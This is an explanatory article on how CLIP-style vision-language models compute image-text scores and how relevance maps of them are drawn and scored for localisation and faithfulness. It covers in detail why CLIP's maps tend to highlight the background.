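# Localisation and faithfulness in explanations of vision-language models

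## How CLIP compares an image with a text

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. One of the best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Given an image and a text, CLIP returns a single number that measures how well they match. People use this number to search image collections and sort images into categories. Developers also build the image-processing half of CLIP, or of a successor, into chatbots that accept images.

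A photograph of a dog on a beach may score high for "a dog" because of the dog, the sand, or a lead lying on the ground, and the score alone does not show which. Researchers therefore draw relevance maps, which are heat maps meant to show which parts of the image mattered for the model's output. With CLIP these maps often look wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* that the simplest kind tends to highlight the background rather than the object named in the text. Such a map may be wrong about the model, or the model may really rely on the background. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how CLIP computes the score.

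### Two encoders and one number

CLIP consists of two neural networks that meet only at the very end. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns the text into a vector of the same length. The words have no influence on how the image encoder processes the picture, so a photograph has the same image vector whatever text it is up against. The model's output, the matching score, is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

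$$S(I,T)=\frac{F_I\cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

Here $F_I$ is the image vector and $F_T$ is the text vector. The score lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on the directions of the vectors.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the encoders on 400 million images and their accompanying texts, collected from the internet. They had first tried training a network to predict each caption word for word. The network learned, but slowly, because many different captions can go with one image. Matching whole captions to whole images was an easier task, and the network learned faster.

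This is contrastive training. At each step the two encoders process a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and compute the matching score of every image with every text, $N \times N$ scores in all. Training raises the scores of the $N$ true pairs and lowers those of the $N^2-N$ false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion pairings per step. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write out the quantity that CLIP's training reduces:

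$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The vectors $x_i$ and $y_i$ represent the image and text of pair $i$, scaled to length one, and $x_i\cdot y_i$ is their matching score. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for text $i$, out of all the images. The model multiplies the scores by $t$, which it learns during training and which Radford and colleagues capped at 100. When $t$ is 100, a difference of 0.01 between two matching scores makes one pairing about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

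This formula represents the whole image as one vector, with no reference to locations within it, and the training data don't mark which pixels show the dog. Anything in a photograph, whether in the object or its surroundings, can reduce the loss if it helps to distinguish the photograph's caption from the other 32,767 in the batch.

A trained CLIP model can classify images without further training. The user writes each category name into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", computes the text vectors once, and then picks the text with the highest matching score for each image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples of the categories. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way. This matches the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an older network trained on 1.28 million hand-labelled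 ImageNet images.

The wording of the text affects the comparison. "Crane" alone could mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet contains both. Putting the category name into the photo sentence raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different sentences added another 3.5. A relevance map also depends on the wording, since it is made for one image and one particular text. It does not automatically explain a classification, which compares many scores. For example, a patch of fur may raise the scores for "dog" and "wolf" equally, without affecting the choice between them.

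### Inside the vision transformer

Radford and colleagues trained two kinds of image encoder. The more widely used kind is the vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted this design from language processing with as few changes as possible.

CLIP begins by cutting the image into squares. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares with sides of 16 pixels. A learned matrix converts the pixels of each square into a vector (768 numbers long in the base-sized model), and the model adds another learned vector that encodes the square's position. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The model also keeps one extra vector, the class token, which starts out identical for every image because it isn't computed from pixels.

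All 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the base size), and each layer performs two operations. The operation that moves information between tokens is attention. From every token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three shorter vectors that come from multiplying the token by three learned matrices. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how strongly the one will draw on the other. A function known as softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one, and each token receives the weighted average of all the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

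$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. A base-sized layer runs 12 of these operations in parallel. Each of the 12, a "head" in the jargon, has matrices of its own, and a further matrix merges their results.

After attention comes the feed-forward network, a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. Neither operation overwrites a token. Both add their result to what is already there:

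$$Z' = Z+\mathrm{Attention}(Z),\qquad Z_{\text{next}} = Z'+\mathrm{FFN}(Z')$$

(The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the tokens before each operation.) A token is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the layers have added so far. A patch token keeps its place in the grid through every layer, but attention can add information from anywhere in the image, so in a late layer the token may not describe its own square.

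### Where the image vector comes from

After the last layer, the encoder takes the class token, normalises it and multiplies it by a learned projection matrix. The product is the image vector $F_I$. (The text encoder works in much the same way, with the token that marks the end of the text in the role of the class token.)

Since the class token started without pixels, and since the feed-forward network handles one token at a time, attention is the only route by which anything about the picture can reach it. In each head the class token receives

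$$o_{\text{cls}}=\sum_i a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_{\text{cls}}\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

with $q_{\text{cls}}$ for the query of the class token, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ for the key and value of token $i$. A patch thus has two ways to affect the result. Its value vector is the material that it supplies, and its key helps to set the weight $a_i$ which that material gets.

Because the class token is a running sum, researchers can test which layers contribute most to it. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) did this on openly available CLIP models by replacing a component's contribution with its average over many images, which removes the information specific to each image. Replacing the contributions of all the feed-forward networks in a large model at once lowered its ImageNet accuracy only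 from 75.25% to 74.12%. Replacing those of the early attention layers also made little difference, and accuracy collapsed only when the replacements reached the last four attention layers. The test measures only direct contributions to the final sum. Early layers also contribute indirectly, by preparing the tokens that later layers use.

The last layer also updates the 196 patch tokens, but CLIP discards the updated versions, so replacing them with random numbers would not change the matching score. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these outputs also play no part in contrastive training and that the score has no gradient with respect to them. (A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when some internal number changes slightly.) The patch tokens that enter the last layer do affect the score, because the layer computes its keys and values from them. A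 map drawn from the discarded outputs, however, uses vectors on which the score does not depend.

### Models that pool differently

The class token is mostly a convention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues took it from text models and found that averaging the patch tokens instead worked about as well once they adjusted the learning rate. Other CLIP-style models, which also use two encoders to give matching images and texts similar vectors, form the image vector in other ways, so findings about the patch outputs that CLIP discards may not apply to these models.

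Radford and colleagues' other kind of image encoder is a ResNet, a network that slides small filters over the image and ends with a grid of feature vectors. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) describes how CLIP turns this grid into one vector through attention pooling. CLIP averages the grid vectors, places the average in front of them to serve as a class token, adds position vectors, and runs a single attention layer, keeping only the class token's output. The grid vectors still contribute to the score through the attention layer's keys and values, although CLIP discards the layer's outputs at their positions.

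SigLIP departs further from CLIP. Zhai and colleagues trained it to judge separately whether each image-text pairing in the batch matches, instead of comparing each pairing with all the others. Its successor, SigLIP 2, has largely overtaken the original CLIP. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for the base-sized model, against 68.3% for a CLIP model with the same patch size and image resolution. SigLIP 2 computes the image vector with a multi-head attention pooling (MAP) head, which pools over the patch tokens instead of using a class token. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, originally dropped the class token to save memory. Their chips padded the number of tokens to a multiple of 128, so adding a class token to their model's 256 patch tokens could increase memory use by up to 50%. Pooling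 over the patch tokens gave similar accuracy without the extra token.

Replacing the class token with the MAP head changes how relevance maps must be computed. The head has a single learned query, the same for every image, which attends to the patch tokens *after* the last layer. The final patch outputs therefore enter the image-text score in SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whereas CLIP's vision transformers discard them. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, had to rework three CLIP map methods for this reason. To compare one patch with a text, for instance, they send its final output through the pooling head as if that patch had received all of the attention. *LeGrad* (2024), a map method that combines gradients with attention, needs a similar change and reads the attention weights of the pooling head instead of those between the tokens.

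### From a score to a map

Methods for drawing relevance maps fall into four families, according to what they measure.

- A similarity map compares each patch token from the last layer directly with the text vector, then arranges the results on the grid of squares and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.
- An attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch, in one layer or combined over several.
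- A gradient map weights the model's internal features by how fast the matching score changes with them.
- A perturbation map comes from hiding parts of the image, over and over, and recording how far the score moves.

The families overlap. Grad-ECLIP (Zhao et al.), for example, applies gradient weights to the value vectors and adds a softened form of attention. The families also differ in what they can show. A plain attention map is the same for "dog" and "frisbee" because the text never enters the image encoder. Perturbation works on any model, even one whose internals are inaccessible, but it takes many runs to produce one map, and the result can change with the size and type of the patches used to hide parts of the image.

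A map from any of these families can be judged on localisation and faithfulness. Localisation is how well the bright areas coincide with the region that people have marked as the dog. Faithfulness is whether the map shows what the score depends on, which can't be established by comparing the map with an outline of the dog. If the sand in the beach photograph raised the score for "a dog", a map that lights up only the dog has located the object but left out part of the explanation.

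## What localisation means and how it is scored

Localisation is how well the high values of a relevance map coincide with the pixels that people have marked as the object named in the text. The map gives each pixel or patch $i$ a value $m_i$, and the annotation is the set $G$ of marked pixels. This definition does not involve the model or its matching score, so once the map exists, anyone can compute a localisation score without running the model.

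Researchers also use "localisation" to mean position information inside a model, or success at tasks such as segmentation. Results for one meaning often don't hold for the others.

### Inside the model, on the map and in a task

A model can contain information about position that a given map does not show. Researchers look for it with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared probes on a single vector for the whole image with probes that first select among the patch tokens. The paper concludes that whether an encoder seems "spatially blind" depends on which kind of probe is used. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed several chatbots that accept images and found information about the order of objects in the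 surrounding background tokens as well as in the objects' own tokens.

A poor map is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information. *TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drew maps in two ways from the same unmodified CLIP model, using COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with annotated objects. In similarity maps, the brightest patch lay inside the object's box for 19.9% of the objects. The figure was 65.7% for maps made by comparing the text with what each patch contributes to the class token in the last layer.

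In other papers, localisation means giving a location as the answer to a task. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot built on CLIP's image encoder, for the coordinates of a box around a named object. They compared each answer with an annotated box by measuring IoU (intersection over union), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For the smaller version of LLaVA, the shares of answers with an IoU above 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 averaged 35.3%. This test did not use relevance maps. Phrase grounding is a similar task with longer texts, such as "the lady with the blue shirt", an example from *Where To Look?* (2026). In segmentation, the system has to assign a category to every pixel.

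A method can score well for its maps and less well for segmentation. Li and colleagues tested their map method, CLIP Surgery, on both tasks using PASCAL Context, a dataset with outlines of objects and their surroundings. The mean IoU was 46.3% for the maps and 29.3% for segmentation. The two tests used different image sizes, but segmentation is also harder because it requires a choice among all the categories at each pixel. In the map test, the researchers supply the names of things in the picture and score the map for each name separately. One step of CLIP Surgery subtracts the same amount from every category's value at a given pixel. This step raised the map score from 43.5% to 46.3%, but it can't change the segmentation, because the category with the highest value stays the same.

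In all of these cases, people decide what counts as correct, by choosing what a probe has to predict or by drawing the boxes and outlines. Some of the drawings are wrong, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues first had to correct missing objects and coarse outlines in COCO. Even a careful outline reflects a human view of where the evidence should be. For example, *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) lists as a failure a map for a sink that highlighted the tap, but the classifier may well have used the tap to recognise the sink, since sinks usually have taps.

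### Pointing at the object

Suppose that a picture of a bird on a lake consists of six patches: two of bird (B1 and B2), two of water (W1 and W2) and two of sky. The text is "a bird", and the annotators have marked B1 and B2. Two methods produce these maps:

| Map | B1 | B2 | W1 | W2 | Sky | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

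*Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the map's highest value. The map scores a hit if that value lies on the object and a miss otherwise. P peaks on B1 and scores a hit, while Q peaks on W1 and misses. The score for a dataset is the share of hits. *Excitation Backprop* also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because one of the methods it compared produced maps only seven cells across.

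A map with a single bright pixel on the bird's eye scores as well in this game as one that covers the whole bird. The 2016 paper included a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. It hit the object 69.5% of the time on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, and 27.7% of the time on COCO. A score of 70% on PASCAL VOC 2007 is therefore very little evidence that a method can locate objects.

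Small objects cause a different problem. When software enlarges a coarse map to the size of the image, the peak lies at the centre of a grid cell, and a small object may contain no such centre. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that an object has to cover about four cells before a good map can reliably hit it. They worked with networks other than CLIP, but their argument is purely geometric. Four cells cover 2% of the image in CLIP's 14 × 14 grid of patches, and 8% in the 7 × 7 grid of models with larger patches.

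*Score-CAM* (2019) extended the game from the peak to the whole map. The energy version is the share of the map's total value that falls on the object:

$$\text{Energy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in G} m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

P has 1.7 of its 2.0 total on the bird, so its energy score is 0.85. Q has 0.4 of 2.1, which gives 0.19. An even map scores the object's share of the image, which is a third here, so almost any map scores high when the object is large. The *Score-CAM* experiment left out images in which the object filled more than half the frame. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues instead divide the energy score by the object's share of the image and call the result lift. An even map then has a lift of 1 whatever the object's size. Neither the energy score nor lift measures how much of the object the map covers, since a map with all its value on B1 gets the highest possible score on both.

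### Thresholds and overlap

To measure coverage, researchers turn the map into a region by choosing a threshold $\tau$ and keeping the pixels at or above it. They then compute the region's IoU with the annotation:

$$\text{IoU}_\tau=\frac{|M_\tau\cap G|}{|M_\tau\cup G|},\qquad M_\tau=\{i: m_i\ge\tau\}$$

At a threshold of 0.5, P selects exactly the two bird patches and has an IoU of 1. Q selects the two water patches and has an IoU of 0.

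The result depends on the threshold. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) points out that the best threshold varies with the data and the model, so a fixed one can put some methods at a disadvantage. The paper proposes scoring each method at the threshold that works best for it over the whole dataset. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the annotation to find the best threshold for each image. This removes an arbitrary choice, but it can also raise the score of a bad map. At a threshold of 0.1, for example, Q selects both the bird and the water, and its IoU rises from 0 to 0.5.

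Other methods choose a threshold without looking at the annotation. For COCO, Chen, Li and colleagues, in *gScoreCAM*, used Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that best separates bright from dark pixels. They then drew a box around the largest bright region and counted the box as correct if its IoU with the annotated box reached 0.5. They report that searching for the threshold instead made little difference to their results.

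Counting correct boxes introduces a second threshold, on the IoU itself. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that boxes with an IoU of 1% and of 49.9% both count as zero. On a dataset of bird photographs, the share of correct boxes reached 98.45%, which makes the problem look solved, but the IoU was only 73.12%.

Object size also affects IoU. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' test on PASCAL VOC 2012, the annotated boxes covered 44% of the image on average. Their own method, which produces concentrated maps, had the best pointing score (94.7%) but an IoU of only 26.1%. Grad-CAM, an older gradient method, scored 89.0% on pointing and 37.8% on IoU. Its maps are more diffuse, so they fill large boxes better. For objects that covered less than a tenth of the image, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method had the highest IoU of all those tested.

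Pixel accuracy uses the same thresholded region but counts every pixel where the map and the annotation agree, including background pixels. It is a poor guide for small objects because a blank map scores 95% when the object fills 5% of the image.

### Order and contrast

Average precision takes every threshold into account. As the threshold falls, the map selects more and more pixels. Precision is the share of the selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the map has selected so far. Average precision weights each precision $P_k$ by the gain in recall at that step:

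$$\text{AP}=\sum_k (R_k-R_{k-1})\,P_k$$

P ranks both bird patches first and scores 1. Q ranks W1 and W2 first, then B1 at a precision of 1/3 and B2 at a precision of 1/2, so it scores their average, 0.42. An even map would score 0.33. Q scores higher than that, even though it ranks the water above the bird, because it ranks the sky last. The score depends only on the order of the patches, so a map with 0.51 on the bird and 0.49 everywhere else also scores 1, although a person looking at it would see almost no difference between the bird and the rest.

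Li and colleagues' 2022 paper introduced mean score contrast to detect reversed maps, which are brighter on the background than on the object. IoU can't fall below zero, so a low value doesn't distinguish a reversed map from one that is merely bad. Mean score contrast is the average value on the object minus the average value on the background:

$$\text{Contrast}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i\in G}m_i-\frac{1}{|\bar G|}\sum_{i\in\bar G}m_i$$

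Here $\bar G$ is the background. The contrast lies between −1 and 1 (papers often print it as a percentage), and a negative value means the map is brighter on average in the background than inside $G$. Averaging can hide a small bright spot on a large background, even though that spot would be enough to lose the pointing game. The 2022 paper rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 before computing the contrast, so a nearly flat map can get a large contrast.

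The next table gives all six scores for the bird picture, with an even map (0.5 on every patch) for comparison.

| Metric | P | Q | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | miss | 1 in 3 by chance |
| Energy | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| IoU at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Pixel accuracy at 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Mean score contrast | 0.78 | −0.23 | 0 |

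P scores better on every metric because the annotators marked the bird. If they had marked the water, Q would have had the hit, an IoU of 1 and 0.81 of its energy inside the marked region.

### Why the ranking depends on the metric

Real maps seldom differ as clearly as P and Q. Zhao and colleagues compared their method, Grad-ECLIP, with CLIP Surgery on ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to ImageNet photographs. Grad-ECLIP scored higher on the pointing game (0.89 against 0.58) but lower on IoU (0.29 against 0.35).

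CLIP Surgery gives similarly high values to the whole object, so its thresholded map covers much of it. It also gives high values to places outside the object, and the map's peak is often in one of them. Grad-ECLIP concentrates its highest values on a smaller area, nearly always within the object, and the threshold removes the rest of the map.

The same disagreement between the pointing game and IoU can occur in the bird picture. A broad map with 0.8 on both bird patches, 0.9 on W1 and 0 elsewhere misses in the pointing game because its highest value is on W1, but its IoU at a threshold of 0.5 is 2/3. A sharp map with 0.9 on B1, 0.3 on B2 and 0 elsewhere scores a hit, but its IoU at the same threshold is 1/2.

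Zhao and colleagues found the same trade-off in their own method, Grad-ECLIP. Its softened attention darkens the surroundings but also parts of the object. When they removed it, IoU rose from 0.29 to 0.33 and the pointing score fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

The trade-off also appears in models other than CLIP. The *Excitation Backprop* paper tested a variant that subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". With one network, the variant raised pointing accuracy on PASCAL VOC from 79.3% to 85.1%. In a separate ImageNet test, which used the map to draw a box around the main object, the variant raised the error rate from 38.7% to 57.0%.

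Which metric is better depends on how the map is used. Li and colleagues, for example, used bright points from their maps to mark the object that the Segment Anything Model, a separate segmentation system, should outline. A few well-placed points can be enough for that, but a map used as the outline itself has to cover the whole object.

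## Why CLIP's relevance maps miss the object

CLIP's similarity maps tend to be brighter on the background than on the object, and they have small bright spots in places unrelated to the text. In 2023, Li and colleagues measured the first fault in five of OpenAI's image encoders: two ResNets and three vision transformers (ViT). In the transformers' names, B and L stand for base and large, and the number is the patch's side length in pixels.

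| Image encoder | IoU, VOC 2012 | Score contrast, VOC 2012 | IoU, COCO | Score contrast, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.8% | −27.9% | 10.5% | −19.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 18.1% | −23.5% | 10.7% | −17.3% |
| ViT-B/32 | 17.6% | −24.1% | 10.2% | −21.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.4% | −19.9% | 9.7% | −23.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | 17.2% | −24.4% | 9.6% | −27.5% |

The contrast for ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012 was −19.9%, which means that the background was on average brighter than the object by about a fifth of the map's full range. The contrast was negative for every encoder on all four datasets in the paper, ranging from −9.9% to −27.9%.

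The IoU hardly changes from one encoder to the next, probably because it has reached a floor. An earlier paper by Li and colleagues, which reported the reversed maps in 2022, used the best threshold for each image and found nearly the same values (17.5% for ViT-B/16). A threshold low enough to include the whole image gives even a useless map an IoU equal to the object's share of the picture.

The maps are reversed rather than random. In the 2022 paper, replacing every value $m$ with $1-m$ raised the IoU for ViT-B/16 from 17.5% to 36.3%. The patch tokens therefore carry information about where the object is, but comparing them with the text tends to give that information the wrong sign.

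The failure depends on the map method as well as on the model, and some methods are less affected than others. With ViT-B/16 on VOC 2012, the 2023 paper measured a contrast of −14.5% for Grad-CAM, but 6.8% and 8.9% for two methods that combine attention weights with signals sent back from the score.

### Training on whole images

CLIP trains on whole images and discards the final patch tokens, so its loss does not require the final token of a bird patch to resemble the text "a bird", or even to keep representing its own patch.

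*Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) tested at each layer how well the cosine similarity between two patch tokens predicts whether the patches show the same category. The test used 1,000 images from each of four datasets. The predictions improved in the early layers and then got much worse, over the last two layers before the final one in ViT-B/16 and over the last seven in ViT-L/14. In those late layers, the tokens lost a lot of local detail and matched the category names only slightly better than before.

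One would expect this pattern if training neglects the patches, but it was observed in finished models, not during training. Whole-image training also can't be the full explanation. Older image classifiers learn from one label per image, and simple maps of them do highlight the object, which is why Li and colleagues found CLIP's behaviour surprising.

The 2022 paper blamed the way CLIP pools the patches into one vector. To test this, Li and colleagues froze CLIP's ViT-B/16 and trained only a new pair of projection matrices, on three million captioned images. They did so with three kinds of pooling:

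- With attention pooling, the contrast was −13.9%.
- With average pooling, it was −4.1%.
- With max pooling, which takes the highest value found in any patch for each number in the vector, it was 16.7%.

With average pooling, every final patch token contributes to the score and influences training, yet the maps still favoured the background. Including the patch tokens in the loss is therefore not enough to correct them, at least when the encoder is frozen.

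The proposed explanation, "semantic shift", is that averaging moves features of the object onto the background and vice versa. The paper tests this by finding, for each of the 512 numbers in the image vector, the patch whose value is closest to the pooled value. Between max pooling and CLIP's attention pooling, that patch changed from object to background or the reverse for an average of 194 of the 512 numbers. This is weaker evidence than the training experiment because the patch closest to an average is only a typical one and need not have contributed much to it.

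### Attention between unlike patches

A year later, the same group attributed the reversal to attention in the last layer. Queries and keys are computed with different matrices, so a high query-key product does not mean that two patches look alike. A water patch may attend mainly to the bird patches and take on their content, while the bird patches take on content from the water. If the layer computed its attention weights from the value vectors, using $v_i\cdot v_j$ instead of $q_i\cdot k_j$, each patch would attend mostly to itself and to similar patches.

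Li and colleagues first took the patch most similar to the text and measured how much of its attention fell inside the object's outline. The share was low in most images with the original attention and high with value-based attention. This result alone proves little, because in a reversed map the patch most similar to the text usually lies on the background, and a background patch that attends to more background is attending to similar content.

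More convincingly, they replaced only the attention in the last layer of ViT-B/16 with value-based attention, and the contrast on PASCAL Context rose from −16.7% to 29.1%. The reversal must therefore arise largely in that layer's attention. The experiment does not show that links between unlike patches are the reason, because value-based attention also leaves each patch with more of its own content, and any reduction in mixing might have helped.

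The 2022 paper had argued that attention was not the cause. One of its tests used DINO, an image encoder trained without any text, whose attention follows objects much better than CLIP's. The resulting similarity map still favoured the background. Attention that looks good as a map evidently does not guarantee that the patch tokens will match the right text.

### Feed-forward layers

Li and colleagues also suspected the feed-forward networks. They took what each attention layer and each feed-forward network adds to the class token, passed it through CLIP's final projection, and compared it with the texts for objects present in the image. The last feed-forward network's output had a cosine of only 0.12 with these texts, well below the cosine between CLIP's final image vector and the names of *absent* objects. The outputs of the first three networks were close to that absent-object level. The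 paper concludes that feed-forward networks push the features away from the right text.

This may not matter much for the maps. The measurement was made on the class token, whereas a similarity map uses the patch tokens. It also doesn't include the cosine between the same feed-forward outputs and the names of absent objects. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a network lowers the match with every text equally, which would not change which text matches best.

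In the direct test, the researchers computed the map along a separate path with value-based attention in several layers. Leaving the feed-forward networks out of that path raised the contrast slightly, from 32.3% to 34.3%. This agrees with the experiment by Gandelsman and colleagues, in which replacing the contributions of all these networks with averages lowered CLIP's accuracy by about one percentage point.

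### Spots that appear for an empty text

Li and colleagues gave CLIP an empty text, containing only the start and end markers, and found that its similarity map had much the same bright spots as the maps for real category names. Across PASCAL Context, the maps for objects in the image were also close to the map for the empty text.

To see how this can happen, split each text vector $t$ into a part $c$ that all texts share and a part $d$ that is particular to the text. For the patch token $p_i$, scaled to length one, the similarity is

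$$p_i\cdot t = p_i\cdot c + p_i\cdot d$$

If $p_i\cdot c$ varies more from patch to patch than $p_i\cdot d$ does, the same patches will be bright for every text. Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 keeps this pattern. A bright spot on the wall in the map for "dog" would then also appear in the maps for other texts.

The researchers tested this by estimating the shared part from the average over all category names and subtracting it. With the attention already changed, this raised the contrast on PASCAL Context from 31.2% to 34.3%. The shared part also affects whole-image scores. Subtracting it from the comparison between class token and text raised average precision at recognising several objects per image from 47.1% to 52.6%.

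These results confirm that a shared component exists and does some harm, but with a gain of three points, it is a minor factor compared with the attention in the last layer. It is less clear why CLIP has this component. The paper proposes that only a few features respond to any one category and the many others show up as noise, but it doesn't test this.

### High-norm tokens

In large vision transformers, a few patch tokens develop much larger norms than the others. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2024) described these high-norm tokens, which appear mostly in patches with little information of their own, such as plain background. According to the summary of that work in *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026), probes recovered little from these tokens about their position or the pixels of their patch, but could classify the whole image well from just one of them.

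Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model uses these patches to store global information. They proposed training models with extra tokens, called registers, which do not correspond to any part of the image and can store this information instead.

High-norm tokens can disturb a relevance map in two ways. First, they are attention sinks, which receive a large share of many other tokens' attention, so they produce bright spots in attention maps. Second, at their positions, a similarity map compares the text with vectors that have lost their local content. *DeCLIP* (2025) showed the first effect in CLIP. After the ninth layer, the class token and the patch tokens attend to the same few background patches, whether a patch token comes from a bird or the branch it sits on. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest in the paper that these patches act as stand-ins for the class token, but they only inspected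 attention maps and did not intervene on the model.

In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the high norms in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In its ViT-B/16, the high norms appear after the feed-forward network of layer 6. When activations were averaged over 1,000 images, fewer than ten neurons in that network (units of its hidden layer) were strongly active at the high-norm positions.

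To test whether such neurons cause the high norms, the researchers took ten they had identified in the layers leading up to that point. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The high norm moved to the chosen patch, and the class token's attention moved with it. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when their activations were equally high. The researchers could also move the high norms into an empty extra token outside the image, which removes them from the patches without retraining.

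Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, look for the cause earlier in the process. Patch tokens can attend to the class token and so take in information about the whole image. In a simplified model in which every patch gives the class token at least a share $\varepsilon$ of its attention, the largest relative distance $\rho$ between a patch token and the class token shrinks from layer to layer:

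$$\rho_{\ell+1}\le\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)\rho_\ell$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, twelve layers reduce the distance to at most 54% of its starting value. The model leaves out the feed-forward networks and learned matrices. It also treats all patches alike, so it can't explain why only a few become outliers.

The order of events in real models fits this account. In the large version of DINOv2, the successor to DINO, the tokens that will become outliers attend strongly to the class token from about layer 13, and their norms grow from about layer 17. The class token attends strongly to them only after that. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) found a similar sequence in CLIP's ViT-L/14, with strong attention to the class token in layers 9 and 10 and attention sinks from layer 11. When they masked the strongest sink, another token took its place.

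Ma and colleagues then capped the attention that patches could give to the class token. Tighter caps lowered the norms of the high-norm tokens further. In DINOv2, blocking this attention completely reduced their average norm by 76%, from 523 to 124. In OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, it reduced the average by only 18%, from 109 to 89, which is still almost four times the norm of other patches. Attention to the class token is thus a major cause of the high norms in DINOv2 and a minor one in OpenCLIP. This is compatible with the finding about neurons, since attention could bring in the global information and the feed-forward networks could then amplify it.

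An experiment by Jiang and colleagues supports the view that a high-norm token loses its local content. CLIP often misclassifies an object when the name of a different object is written on it. In about 1,000 such images, the writing misled the model 50.5% of the time. After the researchers moved the high norms onto the patches with writing, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the writing in the image.

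It is less certain whether the tokens store information about the image. Zhou and colleagues compared them across different images, layers and positions in CLIP and found cosine similarities above 0.98. They conclude that the tokens act mainly as a constant offset that helps align the other features with the text. The tokens could still store information about the image as well. If each token is a shared vector plus an unrelated part that differs between images, a cosine similarity of 0.98 allows the varying part to be a seventh as long as the shared one. In a vector several times the usual length, the varying part could hold a good deal of information.

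High-norm tokens can change position even when the patches' content stays the same. Ro and colleagues made two crops of each image, shifted by one patch, so that nearly all patches appeared in both with identical pixels. They measured how far the class token's attention moved between the crops. In CLIP's ViT-B/16, attention to ordinary patches moved by 2.5 patch widths on average, and attention to high-norm tokens by 5.4. Cropping a photograph slightly differently may therefore move a bright spot in its attention map.

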